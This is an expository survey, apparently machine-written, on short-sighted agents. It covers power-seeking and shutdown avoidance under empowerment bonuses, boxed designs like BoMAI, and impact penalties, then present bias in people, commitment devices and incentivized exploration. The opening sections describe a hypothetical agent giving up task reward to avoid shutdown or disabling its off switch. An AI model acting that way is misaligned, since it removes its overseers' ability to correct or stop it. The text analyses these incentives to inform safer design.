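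### The conflict with safety

Tarsney counts information, resources and survival among the things that increase an agent's power. A short horizon weakens the agent's incentive to pursue any of them for later use. A general reward for keeping options open restores all of these incentives.

An agent with γ = 0 has no reason to prevent a shutdown that would follow its next action. Suppose its designer adds a reward of w for each bit of empowerment in the next state. If the agent could reach 1,024 states by staying on, which is 10 bits, it will give up as much as 10w of task reward to avoid shutdown. Its horizon is still one step, but the bonus rewards it immediately for control over the future. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that empowerment was meant to unify drives such as accumulating money, staying healthy and becoming the leader of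 a gang.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) uses a short horizon to prevent this kind of ambition. Its theoretical agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes reward only for the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. The agent can't affect the outside world until then, and by that point it has received all its reward, so outside power is useless to it. A bonus for options in the outside world would defeat the design by giving the agent a reason to seek that power.

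BoMAI still explores, but not because its reward includes a payment for exploring. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and the probability of this is

min(1, η × expected information gain),

where η is a constant. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while relying on the mentor less and less. The design requires far too much computation to build, and the safety proof needs an extra assumption about what the agent learns. It does show that a designer can schedule exploration separately from the agent's reward, and so need not give the agent a reason to seek power.

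A designer can also reward an agent for keeping specific options open instead of options in general. For example, a reward for backing up a file before overwriting it gives the agent little reason to avoid shutdown.

### Keeping options open for people

Another way to address the conflict is to preserve the overseer's options instead of the agent's. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained coding assistants to write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. Their method uses a language model to estimate the probability of continuations in human-written code, then trains the assistant on the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. For example, if the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, the probability of the whole continuation is 0.9 after one token,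 then 0.72, 0.65 and 0.19. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

In a study with 18 people, 78 percent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. They accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often and deleted 26 percent fewer of the characters they had accepted. In tests with a simulated programmer, the method raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192 percent over ordinary training on examples. The assistant learns only to complete the next piece of code, so the method gives it no reason to acquire resources or stay switched on. But the experiments cover choices a few lines ahead, and don't show whether the method would protect people's control over larger decisions.

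Measuring a person's options is also difficult. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains that human empowerment is calculated for the behavior that would have the most influence, not for what the person will do. An assistant could therefore raise the measure by preserving options the person would never recognize. Turner and colleagues describe a similar problem with their own definition of power. Some choice of numbers would win the lottery, but a player who doesn't know them has no real power to win. The choice of whom to empower matters too. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant can reduce bystanders' influence by helping its user.

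Designers can instead penalize an agent for changing what is possible. Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a method of this kind, *attainable utility preservation*, which Turner discussed on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). In simplified form, the agent's reward is

task reward − λ × average |V(after acting) − V(after doing nothing)|.

Each V is the reward the agent could then get on one of several auxiliary goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a shortcut gives a robot 1 extra unit of reward but breaks a vase, which lowers these values by 4 on average. At λ = 0.5 the penalty is 2, so the robot takes the longer route. The penalty applies immediately, so it works even on an agent with γ = 0, as long as the designer calculates V with a longer horizon.

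Because the formula uses the size of the change, it also penalizes gains. If disabling its off switch raises the robot's values by 4, the robot incurs the same penalty of 2. But writing a reusable tool also raises these values, so the penalty discourages some of the investments that short-sighted agents already neglect. Penalizing only losses would stop discouraging such tools, but it would also remove the penalty for disabling the switch.

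## Present bias in people, and the incentives that correct it

People neglect investments too, but unlike a robot with γ = 0, they often intend to invest and then put it off when the day comes. Economists attribute this to *present bias*, the tendency to give the present extra weight over all later times. Nobody can rewrite a person's objective, so the remedies change the choices or payments the person faces.

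### Planning to invest tomorrow

The standard description of present bias, the β–δ model, values a course of action as

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

Here u₀ is how good or bad the present is for the person, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the same for later periods. δ is an ordinary discount factor, like γ. β, also between 0 and 1, lowers the weight of everything after the present by the same proportion. Phelps and Pollak devised the formula in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about later ones. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) applied it to the conflict between a person's present and future preferences.

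Suppose β is 0.6 and δ is 1, and a day of training takes 5 units of effort and brings a benefit of 8 units the day after. Today the benefit counts as 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, which is less than 5, so the person doesn't train. If they train tomorrow, the effort and the benefit both lie in the future, so β multiplies both by 0.6. Training tomorrow is worth 0.6 × (8 − 5) = 1.8, so the person plans to do it. When tomorrow comes, the effort is immediate and the person again doesn't train.

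Someone with β = 1 and δ = 0.6 also refuses to train today. But they value training tomorrow at 0.6 × (0.6 × 8 − 5) = −0.12, so they don't plan to train then either. Ordinary discounting, however steep, never makes people reverse a plan just because the time to act has come.

O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) distinguishes *sophisticated* people, who foresee their own reversals, from *naive* people, who expect to be patient from tomorrow on. In one example, a person must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The films have values of 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order, and β is 0.5. Without present bias, the person would write the report on the first Saturday and miss the worst film.

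On the first Saturday, a naive person compares losing 3 now with losing 5 next week, which counts as only 2.5, and goes to the cinema. The person reasons the same way on the next two Saturdays and so misses the film worth 13. A sophisticated person knows that they would put off the report on the third Saturday. On the second, they therefore compare losing 5 now with losing 13 later, which counts as 6.5, and write the report.

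Foresight can also make things worse. With a ticket for just one of the four films instead, the naive person waits until the third Saturday because they expect to hold out for the best film. The sophisticated person goes on the first Saturday and sees the worst one. They know they would give in on the third Saturday, and therefore also on the second, so they would gain too little by waiting.

Foresight alone doesn't get anyone to train, either. A sophisticated person knows they will refuse every day, but each day refusing is still better by 0.2. They need a *commitment device*, a way to restrict or penalize their own later choices. If they sign a contract today that fines them 0.3 for not training tomorrow, they will train. A naive person sees no use for the contract because they already expect to train.

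Laibson points out that hard-to-sell assets, such as pensions and houses, also work as commitments. Such assets made up over two-thirds of American households' domestic assets at the end of 1994, though people also have other reasons for owning them.

### A savings account with a lock

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), tested whether people would choose to restrict access to their own savings when the restriction brought no other benefit. With a rural bank in the Philippines, they designed an account that barred withdrawals until a date or balance the client had chosen. It paid 4 percent interest, the same as an ordinary account. The bank offered it to 710 randomly chosen clients. Another group got a visit that encouraged them to save in their existing accounts, and a control group got no visit.

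Of the 710 clients, 202 (28 percent) opened the account. After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group, a difference equal to about 81 percent of clients' earlier savings. The offer group's average includes the majority who turned the account down.

Because the researchers assigned the offer at random, this is fairly direct evidence that it raised savings at the bank, though the standard error of 244 pesos leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. There is less evidence that the lock itself was responsible. Savings rose 288 pesos more among clients offered the lock than among those who got only encouragement, but the standard error was 229 pesos, so the difference could easily be chance. The lock did better on a measure that a few large savers can't distort. Clients offered it were 5.6 percentage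 points more likely than the encouraged clients to increase their savings at all. These figures cover only money at this one bank, so some of the increase may have come from savings elsewhere.

Ashraf and colleagues had also asked clients to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one in a month, and between a smaller sum in six months and a larger one in seven. Women who were impatient only in the first choice were 16 percentage points more likely to open the account. Among men, the difference was under 5 points and not statistically significant. These questions measure present bias only roughly, because present bias concerns when people make an effort or enjoy something, and people can receive money at one time and spend it on something enjoyable at another. Some women may also have wanted the lock to keep money away from relatives.

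Half of the accounts never received a deposit beyond the opening 100 pesos. Of the 62 clients who locked their money until they reached a target balance, six reached it within the year.

### Commitments that fail

A commitment can leave a person worse off if they know about their bias but underestimate it. In the training example, suppose the person believes β is 0.61. They expect training to fall short by 5 − 0.61 × 8 = 0.12, so they sign a contract with a fine of 0.15. The actual shortfall is 0.2, so on the day they skip the training and pay the fine.

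John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, found signs of this mistake in a trial with 913 low-income people in the Philippines. A bank offered half of them an account that required a deposit every week or two and charged a penalty, which clients set themselves, if they stopped. Twenty-seven percent accepted. By the time people reached their savings dates, 130 days later on average, the offer had raised bank savings by 429 pesos per person even after penalties, while the control group had saved 27. But 55 percent of those who opened the account defaulted and paid between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came immediately after opening, so few defaulters had built up any savings.

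John argues that clients set their penalties too low to change their behavior. Bad luck is a less likely explanation for the defaults, because emergencies would have interrupted savings plans at every stage, whereas most clients either stopped at once or finished. People who seemed more aware of their own bias were less likely to sign up, and those who did sign up chose higher penalties and defaulted less. People weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so the comparisons don't rule out other causes, such as overoptimism about income or persuasive marketing.

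Other trials have also found a benefit on average even though many participants failed. In a Philippine program that John reviews, smokers staked their own savings on passing a nicotine test after six months. The offer raised the share of smokers who quit by 3 percentage points, but 66 percent of those who accepted failed the test and lost 277 pesos on average.

Accepting a commitment contract doesn't show that a person wants to make the change it calls for. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 participants. About half of the people who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. Information that made people more aware of their inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering the contracts left people worse off overall, and that a subsidy for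 each visit would have produced the same average change more efficiently. Both estimates depend on their model of how people value exercise.

Even people who know they are present-biased may not want a commitment, because it also restricts them when circumstances change. Laibson's later paper *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* (2015) calculates that the drawbacks of commitment often outweigh its perceived benefits, so demand for it should be the exception. Some people do want strict limits. In *Self Control and Commitment*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues had participants divide money between an unrestricted account and a restricted one. When both paid the same interest, the strictest restricted account attracted more money than the looser versions.

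Naive people can also end up with useful restrictions that they never sought. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) suggests that people may choose organizations whose members have done well. If those members did well because the organization restricted them, newcomers benefit too, without having to understand why.

### Fertilizer offers after the harvest

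A well-timed incentive can help people even if they don't recognize their own bias. Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2011) tested one in western Kenya in *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer*. They estimated that half a teaspoon of fertilizer per maize plant earned an annualized return of 52 to 85 percent. Farmers have money after the harvest but don't need fertilizer until months later, and almost none buy it early. Among farmers who had taken part in a demonstration program, 98 percent planned to use fertilizer the following season, but only 36 percent did.

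In the main program, a field officer visited farmers right after the harvest and offered them fertilizer at full price with free delivery. Farmers had to decide during the visit. Delivery saved a half-hour trip to market and was worth less than a tenth of the price. In the first season, 45 percent of farmers who got this offer used fertilizer, compared with 34 percent of farmers who did not get the offer.

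In the second season, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned farmers to several versions of the offer. The last column of the table gives the estimated percentage-point increase over farmers who got no offer, adjusted because more of that group had used fertilizer before.

| Offer | Time of offer | Used fertilizer (%) | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28 | – |
| Free delivery | After harvest | 38 | 16.5 |
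| Free delivery | Chosen by farmer in advance | 47 | 20.7 |
| Free delivery | When plants needed fertilizer | 33 | 9.6 |
| Half price and free delivery | When plants needed fertilizer | 41 | 14.2 |

A small saving right after the harvest therefore had about as much effect as a half-price offer later. The increase from late free delivery was small enough that it could be due to chance. The evidence that early delivery worked better than late delivery is suggestive but not strong (p = 0.08).

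The farmers' choices of date also point to present bias. A farmer with consistent preferences would ask for the late visit and use the money for other things in the meantime, but 44 percent asked the officer to come right after the harvest. The researchers' model fits this part of the trial imperfectly, since the model predicted that only 35 percent of farmers with a choice of date would use fertilizer.

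In small pilot programs, fewer farmers followed through on fertilizer orders when payment was due later. Between 60 and 70 percent of farmers ordered fertilizer in each version. When they had to pay on the spot, 64 percent bought it, compared with 30 percent when an officer returned for the money after a few days and 17 percent after a few months. The versions ran in different villages and seasons, but a trial with 52 farmers in the same season gave a similar pattern of 47, 29 and 0 percent.

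Forgetfulness is an unlikely explanation, because a reminder to buy early had no significant effect. Farmers were also no more likely to buy when the officer had first offered to buy maize from them for cash, which counts against the idea that they bought on impulse when they felt rich. However, the experiment did not test present bias directly, and farmers who found fertilizer barely worthwhile might also respond to a small saving.

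A season later, farmers who had received the offer no longer used fertilizer more than others did. The visits also took too much staff time to be practical on a large scale. In a cheaper pilot, 30 percent of people who received a coupon for 15 percent off bought fertilizer, but the researchers hadn't yet measured whether this increased its use.

Payments for exercise have a similar weakness. In *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise*, Royer, Stehr and Sydnor found that workers at a large company responded strongly to payments for using its gym, but that the long-run effects were modest at best. The change lasted longer when workers could sign a commitment contract once the payments ended. Only 12 percent of workers offered this contract signed it, according to John's review.

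### How organizations become short-sighted

A firm can neglect the future even if everyone in it is patient, because it learns mainly from recent results. Daniel Levinthal and James March described this process in *The Myopia of Learning* (1993). A firm gets better at the methods it practices, which makes unfamiliar ones look worse by comparison.

Suppose a familiar method yields 10 the next time a firm uses it and improves by 1 with each use. A new method yields 6 at first but improves by 3 with each use. If the firm switches now, the new method's total catches up after five uses, when both total 60. If the firm first uses the familiar method five more times, that method will yield 15 on its next use and the new one will still start at 6. Catching up will then take ten uses, so improving at the familiar method has doubled the horizon the firm needs to justify switching.

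Levinthal and March also describe the opposite trap, in which a firm drops a new method after poor early results, tries another, and never practices any method long enough to use it well. A bonus for novelty would make this worse. Levinthal and March worry more about too little exploration, because the returns to familiar work are usually quicker and more certain.

Their argument is theoretical, so it shows how organizations could become myopic but not how often they do. The mechanism also differs from present bias, in which people plan to change tomorrow and then fail to follow through. These firms correctly judge that the familiar method is better today, so a device that held them to their plans would only keep them using that method.

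### Contracts that reward late success

Gustavo Manso asked in *Motivating Innovation* (2011) how a firm should pay workers if it wants them to try new methods. Suppose a worker has two years. The usual method succeeds in half of all years. A new method either succeeds every year or never does, and the chance that it succeeds is 0.35. Using the usual method in both years gives one success on average. Trying the new method first, and returning to the usual one if it fails, gives

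0.35 + 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.025,

so the firm benefits slightly from the experiment.

If the firm pays the same bonus for every success but dismisses anyone who fails in the first year, the experiment earns the worker 0.70 bonuses on average. The usual method earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the worker chooses the usual method. If the firm keeps the worker after a failure and pays only for success in the second year, the experiment earns 0.675 bonuses and the usual method 0.5. Manso shows more generally that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure and rewards late success. It may pay more for an early failure than for an early success, because a bonus for early success encourages the worker to return to the usual method.

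Florian Ederer and Manso tested the idea in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), where participants ran a simulated lemonade stand. People whose pay depended on profits late in the game explored more than people paid a fixed wage or a share of all profits, and were more likely to find a better strategy. The threat of early dismissal weakened the incentive to innovate. Participants were randomly assigned to contracts, which supports a causal conclusion about the contracts' effects, but a laboratory session is a poor test of whether people will wait years for a reward.

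Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for the effect in the careers of biomedical scientists in the United States in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, tolerates early failure and gives scientists freedom to change direction. The National Institutes of Health, the main government funder, reviews its grants more often, expects specified results and is less forgiving at renewal.

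The researchers compared 73 Hughes investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, adjusting for differences in their previous records. Hughes funding was associated with 39 percent more publications overall and 96 percent more in the most highly cited 1 percent. The investigators also moved into new topics more often and produced 35 percent more papers with less impact than any of their earlier work.

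The extra failures are useful evidence, because if the institute had merely picked rising stars, we would expect more successes but not more failures. But it didn't choose its investigators at random, and it may have seen promise that publication records don't capture. Its support also brought money and prestige, so the study can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure.

All of these contracts depend on people caring about later rewards. In Manso's example, a worker who cared only about the current year would ignore the second-year bonus and so have no reason to try the new method.

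### How far the human comparison goes

Small incentives work on present-biased people partly because they already value the outcome. The person with β = 0.6 counts 4.8 of the training's benefit, so an immediate payment of just over 0.2 is enough to make them train. An agent with γ = 0 counts none of the benefit, so the payment has to cover the full cost of 5.

The smaller payment also leaves more of the judgment to the person. If the training were worth only 6, the person would value it at 3.6 and refuse it even with a payment of 0.2. An agent with γ = 0 will accept worthless training if it is paid slightly more than 5. Duflo and colleagues similarly argue that small discounts on fertilizer do little damage if it turns out to be unprofitable, because farmers won't buy it at nearly full price. A designer who rewards a short-sighted agent for exploring, whether with payment or an overseer's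 approval, has no such check and must judge correctly in advance whether the investment is worthwhile.

Some people respond much less to small incentives than others. Duflo and colleagues estimate that 69 percent of the farmers were patient at some times and impatient at others, 14 percent were always patient, and 17 percent were always impatient. In their model, free delivery after the harvest changes behavior only among farmers in the largest group who are patient when the officer calls. The always impatient farmers are closest to a myopic program, and a small discount doesn't change their behavior.

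Commitment devices transfer even less well to short-horizon agents. An agent with γ = 0 will never adopt one, because it has no future plans to protect. An agent whose horizon ends at a fixed point, such as the end of a task, makes plans but has no tendency to reverse them, because the same consequences count at every step.

An agent whose window slides forward reverses its plans, though not always as people do. Suppose it fully counts the present step and the next two. A course tomorrow costs 5 and returns 8 two steps after that. Today the agent counts the cost but not the return, which is three steps away, so it plans to skip the course. Tomorrow the return falls within its window, so it enrolls. If it foresaw this today, it would pay nearly 5 for a commitment device to stop itself from enrolling, and the device would prevent a worthwhile investment.

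A sliding window can also produce more human-like delays. Suppose the agent faces Hutter's one-time reward, which grows slightly with each step of waiting. The agent always plans to collect the reward two steps later, at the far end of its window. But by then the window has moved to include a larger reward, so the agent waits again and never collects.

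## Paying short-sighted agents to explore

An online shop benefits when customers try unfamiliar cameras, because their reviews help later customers choose. But each customer buys only one camera and wants the one that looks best on present evidence. Researchers call the shop's problem *incentivized exploration*. A far-sighted *principal*, such as the shop, wants high rewards over many choices, but a series of short-sighted agents makes those choices. The principal can pay the agents to try options they would otherwise pass over, or influence them through what it tells them.

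### The price of a trial

In the earlier bandit example, a safe arm pays 0.5 and an unknown arm pays 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. Suppose a new agent makes each choice and everyone sees the results. An agent that tries the unknown arm expects to lose 0.2, so it needs a payment of at least 0.2. The trial raises the average reward of each later choice by 0.15. With N choices left, counting the present one, the principal should therefore pay up to

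0.15(N − 1).

The payment compensates the agent for its loss, so the principal doesn't count the 0.2 a second time. The principal is willing to pay more than 0.2 only when at least three choices are left, the same threshold as before.

If the unknown arm is good with probability p, the agent needs a payment of 0.5 − p to try it, and the trial is worth 0.5p(N − 1) to the principal.

| Chance that the arm is good | Payment the agent needs | Value with 2 choices left | Value with 10 left | Value with 100 left |
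|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 14.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 4.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.495 |

To set the right payment, the principal has to know the odds, the payoffs and the number of choices left. A flat bonus doesn't vary with any of them. Suppose the principal pays 0.2 for the first trial of any new arm. An agent will then try an arm with a 0.3 chance of being good when two choices are left, though the result is worth only 0.15, and even at the last choice, when the result is worth nothing. But it won't try an arm with a 0.1 chance even with a hundred choices left, when the result would be worth 4.95.

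A bonus of 0.4 would prompt that trial, but it is twice what an agent needs to try the more promising arm. It would also lead the agent to try the less promising arm when five choices are left and the result is worth only 0.2.

### Trading money against reward

Peter Frazier, David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Robert Kleinberg analyzed payments of this kind in *Incentivizing exploration* (2014). In their model, the principal discounts future rewards by a factor γ. One of their examples is a funding agency that wants scientists to attempt risky research.

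The principal doesn't have to pay every agent. Han, Kempe and Qiang (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money*, explain that the principal can choose at random between leaving an agent to its greedy choice and paying it to take the arm that an optimal learner would pick. Suppose the greedy arm has an expected reward of g and the other arm d, so the necessary payment is g − d. If the principal counts a unit of money as λ units of reward and leaves agents alone with probability p, its average net benefit per choice is

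pg + (1 − p)[d − λ(g − d)].

At p = λ/(1 + λ), the terms in g cancel, leaving only d. After payments, the principal gets the same average reward per choice as the optimal learner at that stage, but moves through the learner's plan more slowly. At λ = 0.5, p is 1/3, so the principal offers no payment to a third of the agents.

Frazier and colleagues worked out how much reward a given budget can guarantee. Let b be the budget as a share of the total reward the principal could expect if it chose every arm itself. For b up to γ, the share of that total it can guarantee is

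1 − (√γ − √b)².

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a principal that pays agents nothing to explore is guaranteed only 10 percent of the optimal reward. A budget of 10 percent of the optimal reward raises the guarantee to 60 percent, and a budget of 40 percent raises it to 90 percent, so each additional unit of spending raises the guarantee by less.

The formula covers the worst case, in which there are a few excellent arms and many poor ones. The example with one safe arm is much easier. At γ = 0.9, greedy agents get 81 percent of the best possible total without payment, and a single payment of 0.2, about 3 percent of that total, is enough to gain the rest.

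Agents may also value money differently. A professional photographer may be less willing than an amateur to accept a worse camera at a discount. Suppose half the agents in the example value money at only half the normal rate, so they need 0.4 instead of 0.2. If the principal can't tell the two groups apart, it can offer 0.4 and get its trial immediately, or offer 0.2, wait one extra choice on average, and lose another 0.15. With many choices left, the lower offer is better, at 0.35 in total. Han and colleagues prove that better information about how agents value money never lowers the share of reward the principal can guarantee.

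The principal also needs to see which arm the agent chose. A funding agency may not know whether a scientist followed an ambitious plan or stumbled on a result. Suppose the safe arm yields 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so a single result doesn't reveal which arm the agent used. To make the unknown arm equally attractive, the principal would have to pay the agent 1 for every failure. That costs 0.7 on average per trial of the unknown arm, which the agent would try for 0.2 if the principal could see the choice. Han and colleagues show that in some problems, no payment based only on results can get agents to choose the optimal arms.

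In *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents*, Kannan, Kearns and colleagues (2017) calculated how much more a principal must pay when it has limited information in a related problem. The principal pays lenders or landlords not to favor worse applicants over better ones. If it sees everything the agents see, total payments grow roughly with the square root of the number of options. If it sees only whom they chose, and there are at least three options, payments must grow in proportion to the number of options, so a hundredfold increase in options multiplies payments by a hundred instead of about ten. If the principal tolerates a limited number of unfair decisions, payments grow at the slower rate again.

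### Recommendations instead of money

A principal that knows more than the agents can sometimes get them to explore without paying them. Ilan Kremer, Yishay Mansour and Motty Perry published an early scheme for this in 2014, and *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) gives a general account. The principal sees every past result, but each agent sees only a recommendation. Agents know the rule that generates the recommendations, and they follow one only if the recommended arm has the highest expected reward given the recommendation.

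Suppose a familiar arm pays either 0.2 every time or 0.8 every time, with equal odds. A new arm has a 40 percent chance of paying 1 every time and otherwise always pays nothing. The first agent picks the familiar arm because its expected payoff is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the new one, and the principal sees the result. If the principal reveals that the familiar arm pays 0.8, no later agent will try the new one, even though it has a 40 percent chance of being better.

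Instead, the principal can recommend the new arm whenever the familiar one pays 0.2, and also in half of the cases where it pays 0.8. The second agent then gets this recommendation with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Given the recommendation, the expected payoff of the familiar arm is

(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) / 0.75 = 0.4.

This equals the new arm's expected payoff, so the agent has no reason to refuse. Slivkins proves a formula that gives 0.75 as the highest probability the principal can achieve, compared with 0.5 if it reveals the result.

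The third agent is easier to persuade, because the recommendation may now mean that the new arm has proved better. Suppose the principal recommends the new arm if it has proved better or is still untried. Averaged over all possibilities, the third agent gains 0.18 from recommendations of a proven arm and loses 0.10 from recommendations of an untried one, so it complies. At least one of the first three agents therefore always tries the new arm.

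Each agent does at least as well on average by following the recommendation as by ignoring it. But an agent that gives up a familiar arm with a reward of 0.8 for a trial loses 0.4 on average. Each later agent gains 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the trial is worthwhile if there are more than five later agents.

Slivkins also describes a general method, which hides a little exploration among many ordinary recommendations. After some initial trials of the familiar arm, the principal explores with probability ε and otherwise recommends whichever arm looks best. Agents can't tell the two kinds of recommendation apart, and following them is worthwhile if

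ε < ⅓ E[max(G, 0)].

G is how much better the new arm looks than the familiar one, given what the principal knows. In the example, G is 0.2 half the time and negative otherwise, so ε must be below 1/30. This limit is far stricter than the tailored scheme requires. But the method also works with noisy payoffs, and the principal can use any bandit algorithm to choose the exploratory trials.

*Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) presents a more efficient scheme. Its regret grows about as slowly as that of the best ordinary bandit algorithms, apart from a fixed extra amount that depends on the agents' initial beliefs. This amount can be arbitrarily large, and in some examples it grows exponentially with the number of arms.

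The principal can explore only slowly when agents are confident in the familiar arm. If the agents in the example are 99 percent sure that it yields 0.8, the principal can get the second agent to try the new arm at most 1.5 percent of the time. Later recommendations are more credible because they may reflect a successful trial, so the principal can explore more often over time. But it can't be certain that anyone has tried the new arm until the twentieth agent.

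If agents are certain that the familiar arm is better on average, the principal can't persuade them to try the new one by recommending it. Slivkins proves that an agent will try the new arm only if results from the familiar arm could make the new one look better. In the original example, agents already know the safe arm's payoff, so its results can't change their minds and the principal has to pay them to explore.

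These schemes also require agents to trust the principal to follow its announced rule, to reason correctly about probabilities, and not to see one another's results. But Mansour and colleagues point out that payments have drawbacks too. Discounts attract bargain hunters, whose experience may not be typical, and money may not make up for a bad outcome in a medical trial.

### Longer tasks and larger sets of options

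Sometimes an agent chooses a whole plan, as a driver does when picking a route. In *Exploration and Incentives in Reinforcement Learning*, Simchowitz and Slivkins (2021) consider agents that each go through the same unknown environment in several stages. There are usually too many plans for a principal to treat each one as a separate arm. With three situations, three stages and two actions, there are 2⁹ = 512 plans, and earlier methods could require a number of agents exponential in 512.

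Many plans share steps, however, and there are only 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations of situation, stage and action to learn about. Simchowitz and Slivkins give a method for which the number of agents needed grows at most exponentially with the number of combinations, if the rewards for different combinations are independent. It plans as if explored steps had low rewards and unexplored steps had high ones, while keeping its recommendations acceptable to the agents. The method is practical only for small problems, and the principal needs to know in detail what the agents initially believe.

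A large set of related options can also be hard to explore. Suppose each option is a point with d coordinates, and its payoff is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. If the set of options has corners and one corner looks best, a little new information usually doesn't change that, so the principal can't use it to justify a different recommendation. Earlier work by Sellke found cases where the first round of exploration requires a number of agents that grows exponentially with d.

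*Geometry Meets Incentives* (Schiffer and Sellke, 2025) proves that this barrier disappears when the options fill a ball, under mild conditions on the agents' beliefs. Because the ball's surface is round, new information about the weights generally shifts the best option slightly. The principal can therefore recommend an option that leans very slightly in an unexplored direction, learn from the results, and use them to justify leaning twice as far. About ten doublings turn a lean of one-thousandth into a full one. The number of agents needed grows only as a power of d. Schiffer and Sellke note that payments can sometimes get around the barrier too, but regulations and ethics may rule them out.

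### When payments bias the feedback

Customers who receive a discount may rate a product more generously. Suppose a familiar product has a rating of 0.5, a new one deserves 0.4, and ratings rise by half the amount of any payment. A flat bonus of 0.3 then raises the new product's average rating to 0.55, so the worse product appears better.

Paying only the difference between the two current ratings limits this bias. As the new product's rating rises, the payment shrinks, and so does the inflation. The rating settles where

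rating = 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.5 − rating),

which gives 0.43. As long as the inflation is proportional to the payment, this value stays below 0.5 however generous customers are, though chance variation in ratings can still mislead the principal.

Earlier researchers proved that, despite this bias, regret and total payments can both grow only logarithmically when the set of products is fixed and their quality is stable. *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) extends the analysis to products whose value changes, such as snow boots. Old results go out of date, so the principal has to keep paying for new ones. When values change abruptly but only a few times, regret under the cheaper of the paper's two methods grows roughly with the square root of the number of choices, and payments grow roughly with the fourth root.

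*Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2025) covers infinitely many options, where similar options have similar payoffs. Its method considers only options on a grid. If options vary in d dimensions, regret and payments after T choices both grow at most roughly as T^((d+1)/(d+2)). Making 1,000 times as many choices therefore raises this limit about 100-fold when d = 1 and 250-fold when d = 3.

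They simulated 20,000 choices, with feedback inflated by about half of each payment.

| Dimensions | Options on the grid | Regret | Total payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2,774 | 52 |
| 1 | 17 | 223 | 45 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 6,663 | 3,822 |
| 3 | 27 | 2,776 | 73 |
| 3 | 216 | 659 | 240 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 1,174 | 9,790 |

A coarse grid can leave out the best options, while a very fine one makes the principal pay for trials of nearly identical options. Chakraborty and colleagues tuned the spacing for these tests and used a simple linear payoff, so choosing the right grid would probably be harder on a real platform.

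### Agents that explore without payment

An agent that will choose more than once benefits from its own trials. In the original example, an agent with m choices of its own will try the unknown arm at the start for a payment of

0.2 − 0.15(m − 1).

The further ahead an agent looks, the less the principal has to pay it to explore. The payment needed is 0.2 for an agent with one choice, 0.05 for an agent with two, and zero for an agent with three or more. For an agent whose choices never end but who discounts future ones by a factor γ, the payment falls from 0.2 at γ = 0 to 0.05 at γ = 0.5, and reaches zero at about γ = 0.57.

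*(Almost) Free Incentivized Exploration from Decentralized Learning Agents* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that have different tastes and each make a long series of choices. The principal wants to find the arm with the highest average reward across all agents. Any agent that wants to do well over a long period has to test every arm occasionally, so the principal watches and pays nothing in the first half. In the second half, it pays for the trials that would most reduce its remaining uncertainty.

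Foresight also gives agents a reason to delay exploring until they are paid. In the original example, an agent with three choices left gains 0.10 by trying the unknown arm now without payment. If it expects an offer of 0.2 at the next choice, it gains 0.15 by waiting. Shi and colleagues propose a method that stops making offers to any agent that has refused one. They prove that accepting is always in the agent's interest, since each payment equals the highest possible reward.

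In one test, three arms had average rewards of 0.89, 0.47 and 0.01 for one agent, and the same rewards in reverse order for another. The middle arm was the best overall, averaging 0.47 across the two agents compared with 0.45 for each of the others, but neither agent had much reason to use it. The principal identified the middle arm as the best in 53 percent of runs without payments and in every run with them. In a second test, with 30 arms, total payments fell as the number of agents rose, and reached zero above 120 agents. Neither test varied how far ahead the agents looked, so they don't measure how much additional foresight would reduce payments.

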